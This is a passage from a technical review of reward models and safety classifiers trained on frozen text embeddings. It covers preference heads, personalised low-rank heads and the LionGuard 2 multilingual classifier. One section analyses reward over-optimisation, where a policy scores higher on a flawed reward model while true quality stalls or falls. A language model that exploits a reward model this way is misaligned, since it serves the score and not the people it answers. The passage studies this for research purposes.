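Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-2B as reward models to find out how much the frozen encoder reduces quality. They varied the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and set the share of wrong labels at about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45%. The table gives the time needed to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate on 4,000.

| Reward model | Ordinary processor | V100 graphics processor |
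|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on stored embeddings | 8 seconds | not tested |
| Neural network on stored embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA | not tested | 4,755 seconds |

The heads trained on stored embeddings beat the GPT-2 reward model in every setting, and their results varied less between runs. They matched Gemma-2B on Harmless throughout, and did as well or better when labels were few or unreliable. They did worse than Gemma-2B on Helpful, where the fine-tuned model gained more from extra and cleaner labels.

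The embedding-based reward model probably does well with bad labels because it has far fewer parameters than a fine-tuned model with which to fit the mistakes. But a 45% error rate is extreme. If the errors fell at random, each label would carry about a hundredth as much information as a label with a 5% error rate. Sun and colleagues (2024) treat 5% to 38% as the realistic range for people. The gap on Helpful may arise because harmlessness often shows in a refusal or in the tone of the whole answer, while helpfulness can depend on details that one vector captures poorly. The experiments don't test this explanation.

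The set-up limits what these results imply for BGE-M3 in two ways. The vectors were hidden states of a generative language model, so the results are not direct evidence about retrieval-trained embeddings. The labels came from another reward model, which makes the task artificially simple because every response has a single true score and the errors follow the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Human annotators may disagree because they want different things, and no value of $\beta$ reproduces that kind of disagreement.

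The training times also leave out the embedding step. Sun and colleagues argue that embeddings require no extra computation because a language model already computes hidden states while writing a response. This is true only if the head uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, but in their experiments, Gemma-2B embedded responses written by Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. According to the 2024 paper, embedding one full set of 1.4 million responses took about 16 hours on V100 processors, or about 41 milliseconds per response. At that rate, embedding the 20,000 responses in 10,000 comparisons would take about 14 minutes, which is far less than the 79 minutes for Gemma-2B but about a hundred times LightGBM's 8 seconds.

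BGE-M3 can't write responses, so a chatbot whose reward model uses its embeddings has to run it as a second network on every candidate answer. BGE-M3 is smaller than Gemma-2B, so this extra pass takes less compute. Still, embedding can take far more compute than running the trained part of a reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains about 12 million parameters on vectors from a frozen reward model with 7.5 billion. Embedding takes 37 milliseconds per sample, which is not included in the reported 1.54 hours of training on a graphics processor.

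### Retrieval-trained embeddings and human labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid both limits. They embed responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a retrieval-trained model with 1,536 numbers per vector, and train a logistic regression head on the difference between the two responses' embeddings to predict real people's choices. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B as a reward model on the same data. An eight-billion-parameter version generally did no better.

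The measure is AUC, the chance that the head gives a higher probability to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which the first response lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the frozen embeddings' improvement over guessing as a share of the fine-tuned model's improvement.

| Dataset | Frozen embedding, linear head | Fine-tuned 3B reward model | Share of the improvement |
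|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by chatbot users) | 0.712 | 0.716 | 98% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | 0.711 | 0.769 | 78% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data) | 0.647 | 0.789 | 51% |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | 0.674 | 0.722 | 78% |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.770 | 0.833 | 81% |

These results are a better guide to what a head on BGE-M3 might achieve than anything measured on Gemma-2B's hidden states. On chatbot votes, fine-tuning added almost nothing. On HH-RLHF, the same family of data that Sun and colleagues used, the frozen embeddings achieved only half of the improvement with human labels. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the labels alone, but it is a reason not to rely on the simulated comparison.

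Movva and colleagues also made the task easier for embeddings. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because they thought text embeddings were unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. They also removed non-English text, so the study did not test how well a multilingual head would do.

### Why the prompt and response belong in one embedding

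The linear head in that comparison received only the responses. Adding the prompt as a second vector would not have made its rankings depend on the prompt, because the prompt's part of a linear score cancels when two responses are compared. With separate embeddings of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, and one set of weights for each, the score is

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot e(x) + v \cdot e(y)$$

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the difference between the scores is

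$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = v \cdot \big(e(A) - e(B)\big)$$

Training therefore gives no information about the weights $u$, so they stay at their starting values. Suppose response A explains photosynthesis in one line and response B explains it in a page. If the head ranks B higher for a prompt that asks for a detailed explanation, it also ranks B higher for a prompt that asks for one line.

Multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry, written $\odot$, solves the problem:

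$$r(x,y) = v \cdot e(y) + w \cdot \big(e(x) \odot e(y)\big)$$

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \big(v + w \odot e(x)\big) \cdot \big(e(A) - e(B)\big)$$

Multiplying the prompt and response embeddings elementwise lets the prompt change the weight on each number in the response's embedding, so a page of explanation can score well for one prompt and badly for another. With BGE-M3 vectors, this adds 1,024 weights to the head. A separate weight for every combination of a prompt number and a response number would require about a million. The design model in *TASTE* embeds the written brief and the image separately, then feeds its head these products and the absolute differences between the two vectors.

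A neural network can avoid the cancellation without products. A hidden unit that outputs zero below some threshold can receive both vectors, so the prompt can determine whether a feature of the response affects the unit's output. Decision trees can do the same by splitting first on a number from the prompt and then on one from the response. The trees need at least two splits, because if each has only one, the total is again a prompt part plus a response part, and the prompt part cancels.

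The choice of head matters less when the prompt and response are encoded as one text. The encoder's attention mixes the words of both, so the embedding $e(x,y)$ is not a sum of a prompt term and a response term. Even a linear head can therefore rank the same responses differently for different prompts.

Adding the prompt has improved predictions of real preferences less than one might expect. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.717 with the response alone, 0.722 with the prompt added and 0.726 with terms that combine the two. They suggest that a response often repeats what matters in the prompt, as when an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Excluding mathematics and coding probably also made the prompt matter less, since a correct answer to one such question is usually wrong for another. The combined terms had a larger effect on HH-RLHF, where they raised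 the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. They are worth including for that gain, since they add almost no computation.

### Bradley-Terry heads and ordinary classifiers

Choosing the best of several responses only requires scores that rank them correctly. In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues use this to justify a simpler training method. They split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier on them. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning. This method works with off-the-shelf programs such as LightGBM, which take one label per example. Its drawback is that the labels don't record which responses were compared, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad answer that lost to a mediocre one.

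The experiments covered more than 12,000 combinations of head, response-writing model, label quality and number of labels, all using Gemma-2B embeddings. Bradley-Terry heads performed better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but classifiers were more robust as the error rate rose. At the default reliability of $\beta = 1$, classifiers performed better at every size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. Training both is therefore worthwhile for human preference data, where errors are common, particularly since the second head takes seconds to train.

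The same paper proves that a neural-network head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the embedding contains everything that determines quality. The guarantee is also very weak at practical sizes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)b}{(1+\alpha)b + d}}$$

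where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the length of the embedding, $b$ measures how smooth the reward function is, and $\alpha$ measures how rarely the true probabilities come close to 0 or 1. With $b = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 2{,}048$, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving the bound would take roughly $2^{513}$ times as many comparisons. Heads that learn from 10,000 pairs succeed because real preferences are much simpler functions of the embedding than the theorem allows for.

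Sun and colleagues also propose comparing responses to different prompts. Two answers sampled from the same model for the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators are likely to make mistakes when comparing them. If the answers' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\beta$, an annotator labels about 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the standard deviation raises this to 77.8%. Pairing answers across prompts widens the average gap in scores, and in the experiments it produced better heads. The advantage was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality and mostly disappeared when they differed widely.

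That result depends heavily on the simulated annotator. A golden reward model can score any two texts, but a person may find it meaningless to say whether a poem is better than a tax explanation. If the golden model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, part of the wider score gap between answers to different prompts was arbitrary. People would have to label such pairs before anyone could recommend the method for human data.

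### Over-optimisation and ensembles

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about the responses it scores highest. Selecting the top response out of hundreds favours both good responses and those whose quality the model overestimates. Selecting from more and more responses eventually leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or falls.

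Errors in the head's scores lower the quality of the response it selects. Suppose the true quality of 500 responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the head's score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring response will score about 4.3 above the average, but half of this is error, so its true quality is only about 2.1 above the average. A perfect reward model would select a response about 3.0 above the average. Averaging ten heads with independent errors would cut the error variance to a tenth and raise the selected response's true quality to about 2.9 above the average.

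In this example, adding candidates never lowers the quality of the selected response, but it can when the reward model's errors are larger for unusual texts. Training a language model against the reward makes this problem worse, because it moves the language model towards texts unlike the ones in the comparisons.

Earlier papers had reported that averaging several fine-tuned reward models, called an ensemble, reduces over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with ensembles of ten heads on stored embeddings. They trained 12,000 heads in total, covering two kinds of head, two tasks, three response-writing models, four levels of label quality and five dataset sizes, with five runs of each combination. A server with 128 processor cores trained and evaluated the 6,000 LightGBM heads in 4.9 hours and the 6,000 neural networks in 17.3 hours. At 4,755 seconds each, 12,000 Gemma-2B reward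 models would take one V100 about 1.8 years.

The ensembles selected clearly better responses, which confirms the main finding of the earlier work. LightGBM generally gained more than the neural networks. The benefit shrank when only about 5% of the labels were wrong, as one would expect if averaging mainly cancels errors that the heads learn from bad labels. All ten heads share one encoder, so an ensemble can't correct for information missing from the vectors. The ensembles were tested only on choosing among stored responses, so it remains unclear how they would hold up under the stronger pressure of training a language model against them.

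Because retraining a head takes little compute, developers can also update it as the language model changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning. It freezes the language-model part of a trained reward model and updates only the head, since retraining the whole model would take too much compute.

Pairwise accuracy can hide over-optimisation. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a linear head on a frozen vision-language model and reports that higher preference accuracy does not always lead to better best-of-N selection. Retraining the head on checked outputs from the captioning model in use improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy. Someone who wants a head to select a chatbot's answers should therefore test how well it chooses among several answers from that chatbot.

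### Finding out what a preference head rewards

A linear head on a 1,536-dimensional embedding has 1,536 weights, none with an obvious meaning. Movva and colleagues make the embeddings interpretable with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few active features. They train it on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs where the feature is strongly active. A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions fail.

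On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers used principal components, a standard way of summarising vectors. Predictions from the features had an average AUC of 0.672, and their improvement over guessing was 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. Most of what a linear head can use in these vectors therefore corresponds to a few dozen describable differences.

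The features reveal some preferences that a developer would not want to train into a chatbot. In the LMArena data, with length held constant, refusing lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and in many of the pairs containing a refusal, the winning response was unsafe. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators objected because the topic was irrelevant, as when someone asked for help building a website and got advice on renewable-energy hosting. A head trained on these labels might still penalise sustainability in answers to questions about the environment.

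Movva and colleagues corrected the LMArena data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Stored embeddings can therefore help clean data even when the final reward model is fine-tuned.

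Preferences can also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, so a head trained on a mixture of these datasets learns a compromise that may suit neither audience. Annotators within a dataset also disagree about some features, which is one reason to train a separate head for each person.

The method does not seem to depend on OpenAI's model. Embeddings from an open model based on ModernBERT produced similar features on HH-RLHF, so BGE-M3 plausibly would too. The hidden states of generative models may yield different features. *SparseRM* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to one such model, Gemma-2-9b-it. On questions that test truthfulness, its most prominent features included one for untrue remarks and one for negation or disagreement. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features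 into a reward model, and one of them covers privacy, respect and responsible communication.

### The case for end-to-end training

Sun and colleagues give two arguments against their own approach. First, deep learning systems that learn representations and predictions together have repeatedly beaten those that learn them separately. Second, computation keeps getting cheaper, so the savings from frozen encoders may stop mattering. They accept that their position may hold only for a limited time. They also note that language models' hidden states are optimised for generating text, and call for general-purpose embeddings designed for reward modelling.

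Their results on Helpful support the first argument, and so does work on images. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trains a head of about 10 million parameters on a frozen image generator of 8.1 billion. The head scored 57.5% to 78.0% on four preference benchmarks, and fine-tuning the whole generator added 5.3 to 9.5 points. For text, *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that small encoders did much better when fine-tuned to fill in a missing word that states the preference than when given a head on a pooled vector.

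With too little data, however, fine-tuning the encoder can do worse than training a head on frozen embeddings, as it did in *TASTE*. The dataset covers nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each, and five professional designers ranked four images per prompt. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for the best single-score head on frozen Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B vectors. Giving the head both designs at once brought accuracy to 61.1%, which should be judged against the 74.1% average agreement between a single designer and the panel's majority.

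That last improvement is less solid than it looks, because it came mainly from pairs on which the designers split three to two, where accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.2%. Accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.3% on pairs where all five agreed, although a better model of designers' taste should do best where their taste is clearest. Both frozen heads still did better than HPSv2.1, an existing scorer trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, which agreed with the designers' majority 54.3% of the time. This comparison is approximate because the heads were scored on a held-out part of the dataset and HPSv2.1 on all of it.

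## One encoder with a separate preference head for each person

### What a single score averages away

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a detailed answer and 30 prefer a short one. A shared reward model fits these choices best when it scores the detailed answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because σ(0.85) is about 0.7. It then ranks the detailed answer first for everyone and is wrong for 30 people. If the group splits evenly, the best score difference is zero, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart. More comparisons don't help, because nothing in the model's input identifies the person.

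Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, report an extreme case. On UF-P-2, a benchmark whose simulated users care about different aspects of quality, a shared reward model scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Real people also disagree widely. In the PRISM dataset, about 1,500 participants rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100, and Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) note in *PEARL* that the same response can get 85 from one person and 40 from another. (Two methods in this field are also called PRISM, but they have no connection with the dataset.)

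With a frozen encoder, a response's embedding is the same for every reader, so scoring the response for another person takes only one more weighted sum. A linear head on BGE-M3 takes up about 4 kilobytes, so heads for a million people would fit in about 4 gigabytes.

The harder limit is data. If someone has made only 12 comparisons, a head with 1,024 weights can almost always fit all 12 answers perfectly, whatever they were. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one user's answers alone, and these models needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. With 5 to 40 comparisons, they did best when the underlying language model was frozen. Fine-tuning it helped only with 100 or more.

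### Shared basis functions and a few personal weights

A low-rank reward model learns most of the head from everyone's comparisons and leaves only a few numbers to each person. In PerSPL, Xu and colleagues write the score that user $u$ gives to a response with embedding $e$ as

$$r_u(e) = \frac{e^{\top} V \pi_u}{T}$$

$V$ is a matrix with one row for each number in the embedding and $B$ columns. Each column is a linear head, called a basis function, so $e^{\top}V$ is a list of $B$ scores. The user's weights $\pi_u$, which are positive and add up to 1, combine these scores into one. $T$ is a constant, set to 100, that keeps the scores small. Training fits $V$ and the known users' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, $V$ stays fixed and training fits only that user's weights.

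| Numbers to learn | Skywork vectors (4,096) | BGE-M3 vectors (1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| Full linear head for a new user | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Weights for a new user, 2 basis functions | 2 | 2 |
| Weights for a new user, 5 basis functions | 5 | 5 |
| Shared matrix $V$, 2 basis functions | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Shared matrix $V$, 5 basis functions | 20,480 | 5,120 |

Xu and colleagues use five basis functions on one dataset and two on the others. Each person's weights add up to 1, so when there are only two basis functions, the weight on one determines the weight on the other.

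In this invented example, response A is long and detailed and response B is brief. The first basis function gives higher scores to more detailed responses, and the second gives higher scores to briefer ones. The scores are already divided by $T$.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First basis function | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Second basis function | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12% |
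| Ana (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Ben (weights 0.2 and 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 23% |
| Shared head (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |

The scores for Ana and Ben use the same two embeddings and the same $V$, but they rank the responses in opposite orders. The shared head scores the two responses equally. In this form, nobody's preference for detail can be stronger than the one the first basis function represents, and someone whose tastes lie outside the range of the basis functions gets the nearest mixture.

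### How the methods fit a new user

*Reward factorisation (PReF).* Shenfeld and colleagues use six or eight basis functions and let the weights take any value, including negative ones. With the basis functions fixed, fitting a new user is an ordinary logistic regression. The method chooses each new question by finding the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain given the answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones. The main directions in the basis functions were interpretable, and GPT-4 labelled them with phrases such as "Informal vs. Formal".

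*LoRe* has the same kind of head as PerSPL. It keeps the basis functions fixed and fits a new user's weights to that user's comparisons.

*Meta-learned heads (MRM).* Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep two basis functions and focus on learning good starting weights. Training simulates a new user by taking a known one, adjusting the starting weights by one step on a tenth of that user's comparisons, and measuring the loss on the rest. It then updates the starting weights and the basis functions to reduce that loss, emphasizing the users who are hardest to predict. Fitting a real new user takes only one or a few steps from the learned starting weights.

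In *PerSPL*, Xu and colleagues also train on responses that nobody has labelled. They first train the low-rank head with a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which makes scores more comparable across prompts. For each user, they then estimate how likely a response with a given score is to be one the user prefers. They use these estimates to label the responses they can classify confidently, so the same response can get opposite labels for two users. Finally, they retrain on both the original and the new labels.

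*Test-time training (P-TTT).* Wang and colleagues change the language model itself for each user. When the model reads a pair the user has already judged, it adjusts one weight matrix in every sixth layer, using a formula that needs no backward pass. In a simplified one-layer version, the change to a new response's score is proportional to

$$\sum_i (k_i^{+} - k_i^{-}) \cdot k$$

where $k$ is the response's internal vector and $k_i^{+}$ and $k_i^{-}$ are the vectors of the responses the user chose and rejected. A response gains if it resembles the chosen ones. The same sum over stored embeddings would be a personal linear head, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. Their final vectors differ from user to user, so one stored embedding can't serve everybody.

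Their paper also gives a reason not to just paste a user's past choices into the prompt. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, a model trained to read such histories changed only 14% of its previously correct predictions, while P-TTT changed 78%.

| Method | Encoder | Frozen? | Learned for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative model | Not stated for the training of the basis functions | 6 or 8 weights |
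| LoRe, as Xu and colleagues ran it | Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Yes | A few weights |
| MRM | Skywork-Reward, versions 1 and 2 | Yes | 2 weights |
| PerSPL | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Yes | 2 or 5 weights |
| P-TTT | Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B | No, fully fine-tuned | Changes inside several layers |
| PEARL | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder | Yes | 32 numbers |

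### Gains over one shared head

Xu and colleagues ran four of the approaches on the same stored Skywork vectors. The table gives pairwise accuracy for new users, in percent. "Original head" is Skywork's own head, with no further training.

| Dataset | New users | Comparisons from each | Original head | One shared head | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100 simulated | 9 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
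| HelpSteer2 | 50 simulated from human ratings | 10 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 real annotators of summaries | 50 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 19 real chatbot users | 12 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 81.0 |

On simulated users, PerSPL beats the shared head by 6.5 and 8 points. Simulated users suit the method because each one's taste is defined as a weighted mixture of a few scores, which is what a low-rank head assumes. The shared head is also a weak baseline on HelpSteer2, where it did worse than the original head it was meant to improve on. PerSPL beats the original head there by about 4 points.

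The same doubt applies to Reddit TLDR. PerSPL beats the shared head by almost 6 points there, but a shared head reached 67.8% when Cai and colleagues tested one on the same data with the same number of comparisons per user. Training settings matter about as much as the method. PerSPL's head, trained on labelled comparisons alone, scored 69.5% for known Reddit users, while LoRe scored 65.3% with a head of the same design. Adding the unlabelled responses raised PerSPL's score by 1.2 points for known users and 0.4 for new ones.

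The comparison by Cai and colleagues is the least encouraging for personalisation. They used the original PRISM choices of 1,287 people with about six conversations each, half of them kept for testing. One shared head scored 64.4%, while LoRe's personal weights lowered accuracy to 63.0%. MRM scored 64.9% with version 1 of the Skywork vectors. The shared head apparently used the same version, so the gain from personalisation was half a point. On Reddit TLDR, the gain was 1.0 to 1.2 points. MRM's higher published scores use version 2 of the vectors, so part of that improvement comes from a better encoder. When Cai and colleagues removed the learned starting point and fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, also below the shared head.

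The largest gain for real people that doesn't depend on a weak baseline is on Chatbot Arena, at nearly 3 points for both known and new users. The result comes from 38 people and 571 test comparisons, so the gain is roughly 16 comparisons. The published confidence intervals measure variation between five training runs on the same 38 people, so they don't show how well the result would hold for other people.

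The studies of PReF and P-TTT rely mostly on simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many people to judge the same pair of answers, which PRISM's participants rarely did, so they used GPT-4o to simulate the participants' choices. They also ran a small human study in which 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions and then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's default ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). These answers were revisions of the default ones, selected from a large pool, and the study did not test selection with a shared head. Some of the advantage may therefore come from revision and selection rather than personalisation.

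For P-TTT, Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model for every method.

| Dataset (all simulated users) | One shared model | Past choices in the prompt | MRM | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9 | 53.3 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8 | 51.1 | 58.2 | 61.3 |

P-TTT scores 3 to 6 points higher than MRM, which is evidence that two weights can be too few when tastes differ in complicated ways. But the shared model's score on PersonalLLM is 40 points below the shared head's score in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The encoders differ, and the two teams probably chose users and pairs differently, so accuracies from the two papers can't be compared.

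### Noise in one person's choices

Personal data is noisy mainly because there is so little of it. Cai and colleagues report that even MRM is right only 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users. Luck could produce almost the same figure, so it need not mean that the method fails a group with unusual tastes. PRISM has about 18 rounds of rating per participant, and using half for testing would leave about nine test comparisons each. If a head were right 65% of the time for every person, with nine test comparisons each, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. MRM puts extra weight on hard-to-predict users, but this raised accuracy for the worst tenth by less than a percentage point.

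It is nearly impossible to tell whether a personal head has helped any one person. The Chatbot Arena users had about 15 test comparisons each, so an individual accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points. A sensible default is to start each person with the shared head and adjust it only as their comparisons accumulate, which is close to what MRM does.

A low-rank head also stops improving early. Xu and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per new HelpSteer2 user from 10 to 50, and accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. The head has so few weights that a few comparisons are enough to fit them, and more comparisons add little. Having few weights seems to protect against bad labels. When they reversed 40% of the labels, PerSPL's lead over MRM grew from about 1 point with clean labels to 5 points.

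### Evidence from a small general-purpose encoder

Among these methods, only PEARL uses a small general-purpose embedding model. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy embed PRISM's responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a Sentence-BERT model that gives 384 numbers per text, and leave its weights unchanged. Everyone shares one neural-network head with about 100,000 parameters. The head receives the response's embedding and 40 numbers describing the person, 8 from PRISM's survey answers and 32 learned.

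The task is to pick one of four responses, and the score is the average rating of the picked response, rescaled from 0 to 1. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept only the 18.5% of cases in which the ratings differed by more than 0.3, which makes good choices easier to recognise. A head trained in advance averaged 0.664, compared with 0.554 for random picks and about 0.875 for always picking the favourite. Vectors from a small encoder can therefore help choose between responses. This fits Movva and colleagues' result on PRISM, which used OpenAI's retrieval-trained embeddings and a single shared head.

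It is unclear how much of that comes from personalisation. PEARL is mainly designed to handle changing tastes, so most of its tests reverse some users' ratings partway through. With half the users reversed, removing the 40 personal numbers lowered the average rating from 0.641 to 0.612. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy attribute this to the numbers helping the head identify users whose tastes had changed. Measuring the value of a personal head would require the same comparison with stable preferences, which they don't report. The head also went through the same interactions ten times, but real users don't repeat their choices that often. After one pass, it scored 0.544, barely above the 0.541 for random picks.

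MRM did badly on the MiniLM vectors, scoring 0.554 against 0.542 for random picks. This is weak evidence of how MRM would do with a small encoder in ordinary use, because its basis functions were fixed before half the users' ratings were reversed.

None of these studies fits low-rank personal heads to retrieval-trained vectors and compares them with a shared head on real people's choices. The gain from personal heads on BGE-M3 vectors could be smaller than the 0.5 to 3 points seen with Skywork vectors, because the basis functions would have to be learned from vectors from an encoder that wasn't trained on preference data. It could also be larger, if a shared head on such vectors leaves more room for improvement. With a multilingual encoder, weights fitted on a person's English comparisons might also work in another language, but the PerSPL benchmarks are all in English and don't test this.

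Collecting enough choices to detect a difference between the shared and personal heads is the expensive part of testing them. If the heads disagree on a tenth of the test comparisons, a one-point gain in accuracy is two standard errors from zero only with about 4,000 comparisons, pooled across all participants.

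## Multilingual safety classifiers on frozen embeddings

A safety classifier estimates whether a text is harmful. Developers run one on a user's prompt before the chatbot receives it, on the chatbot's response before the user sees it, or on both. With a frozen encoder, the method is the same as for a preference model, except that each text has its own label: $y = 1$ if it is harmful and $y = 0$ if it is safe. The head outputs a probability of harm $p$, and training minimises the cross-entropy

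$$\mathcal{L} = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Unlike preference pairs, which determine only the differences between scores, harm labels determine each score itself, so a developer can block every text above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The same threshold works well across languages only if a given score corresponds to about the same risk in each one.

### Taxonomy, data and heads in LionGuard 2

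*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a classifier of this kind built by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The classifier covers English, Chinese, Malay and, less fully, Tamil. Much of the text it screens is Singlish, an everyday Singaporean English full of local slang and words from the other languages.

The taxonomy has six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. All except insults and violence have two severity levels. Hateful content, for example, runs from discriminatory remarks (level 1) to calls for action or violence against a group (level 2). The definitions follow Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which do not list sexuality as a protected trait. A slur about someone's sexuality therefore counts as an insult and not as hate, including when the head is reused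 elsewhere.

The 26,207 training texts consist of 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as requests to a chatbot, and 3,776 English texts from public datasets. About 13% are unsafe. To choose the labellers, Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators, using a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The three models that agreed most with the humans (Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) then labelled every text. The team discarded texts on which the three disagreed, because this gave better results than a majority vote. Doing so probably also removed many borderline texts, which are the hardest to classify.

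The head starts with two shared layers that turn the embedding into a shorter vector $h$. Each category then has its own small output layer. For a category with two levels, this layer gives two probabilities:

$$(p_1, p_2) = \sigma(\text{Dense}_2(h)), \qquad p_1 = P(y > 0), \quad p_2 = P(y > 1), \qquad 0 \le p_2 \le p_1 \le 1$$

Suppose a comment gets $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.3$ for hateful content. The probability is then 0.2 that it isn't hateful, 0.5 that it is discriminatory and 0.3 that it is hate speech. With this design, each example of hate speech also trains the level 1 output. The logistic function alone doesn't keep $p_2$ below $p_1$, so the model has to learn that order from the data or have it enforced by an added constraint.

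Another output labels each text as safe or unsafe, and adding it raised the overall scores. It doesn't always agree with the category outputs. On a Singlish test, it flagged about 10% of the texts when no category output had passed its threshold, so a moderator would get a warning without a reason.

The head has 0.85 million parameters and takes up 3.2 megabytes. In a pilot test, training it took about a minute on an ordinary processor. Embedding the texts takes much longer, since the embedding call handles about 250 tokens per second, compared with about 15,000 for the head. At 40 tokens per text, embedding the training set one text at a time would take 70 minutes, although batching would shorten this.

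### The same head on different encoders

Tan and colleagues trained the same head design on vectors from six general-purpose embedding models, so the results are direct evidence about the kind of vector that BGE-M3 produces. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags), on a scale from 0 to 100. RabakBench is a public benchmark of Singlish texts with translations into the other three languages.

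| Encoder | Numbers per vector | Internal test | Singlish | Chinese and Malay (average) | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 1,024 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 56.4 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 1,536 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 52.6 | 3.8 |
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 1,024 | 64.3 | 44.6 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| BGE-M3 | 1,024 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 51.0 |

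The table leaves out the sixth model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, because its published scores are unreliable. Three of its five scores are identical to those of Cohere's older model, and its internal test score of 87.2 would put it ten points ahead of OpenAI's model, which Tan and colleagues describe as the best. They also list LionGuard 2's Chinese and Malay scores in opposite orders in two tables. Averaging the two languages avoids guessing which order is right.

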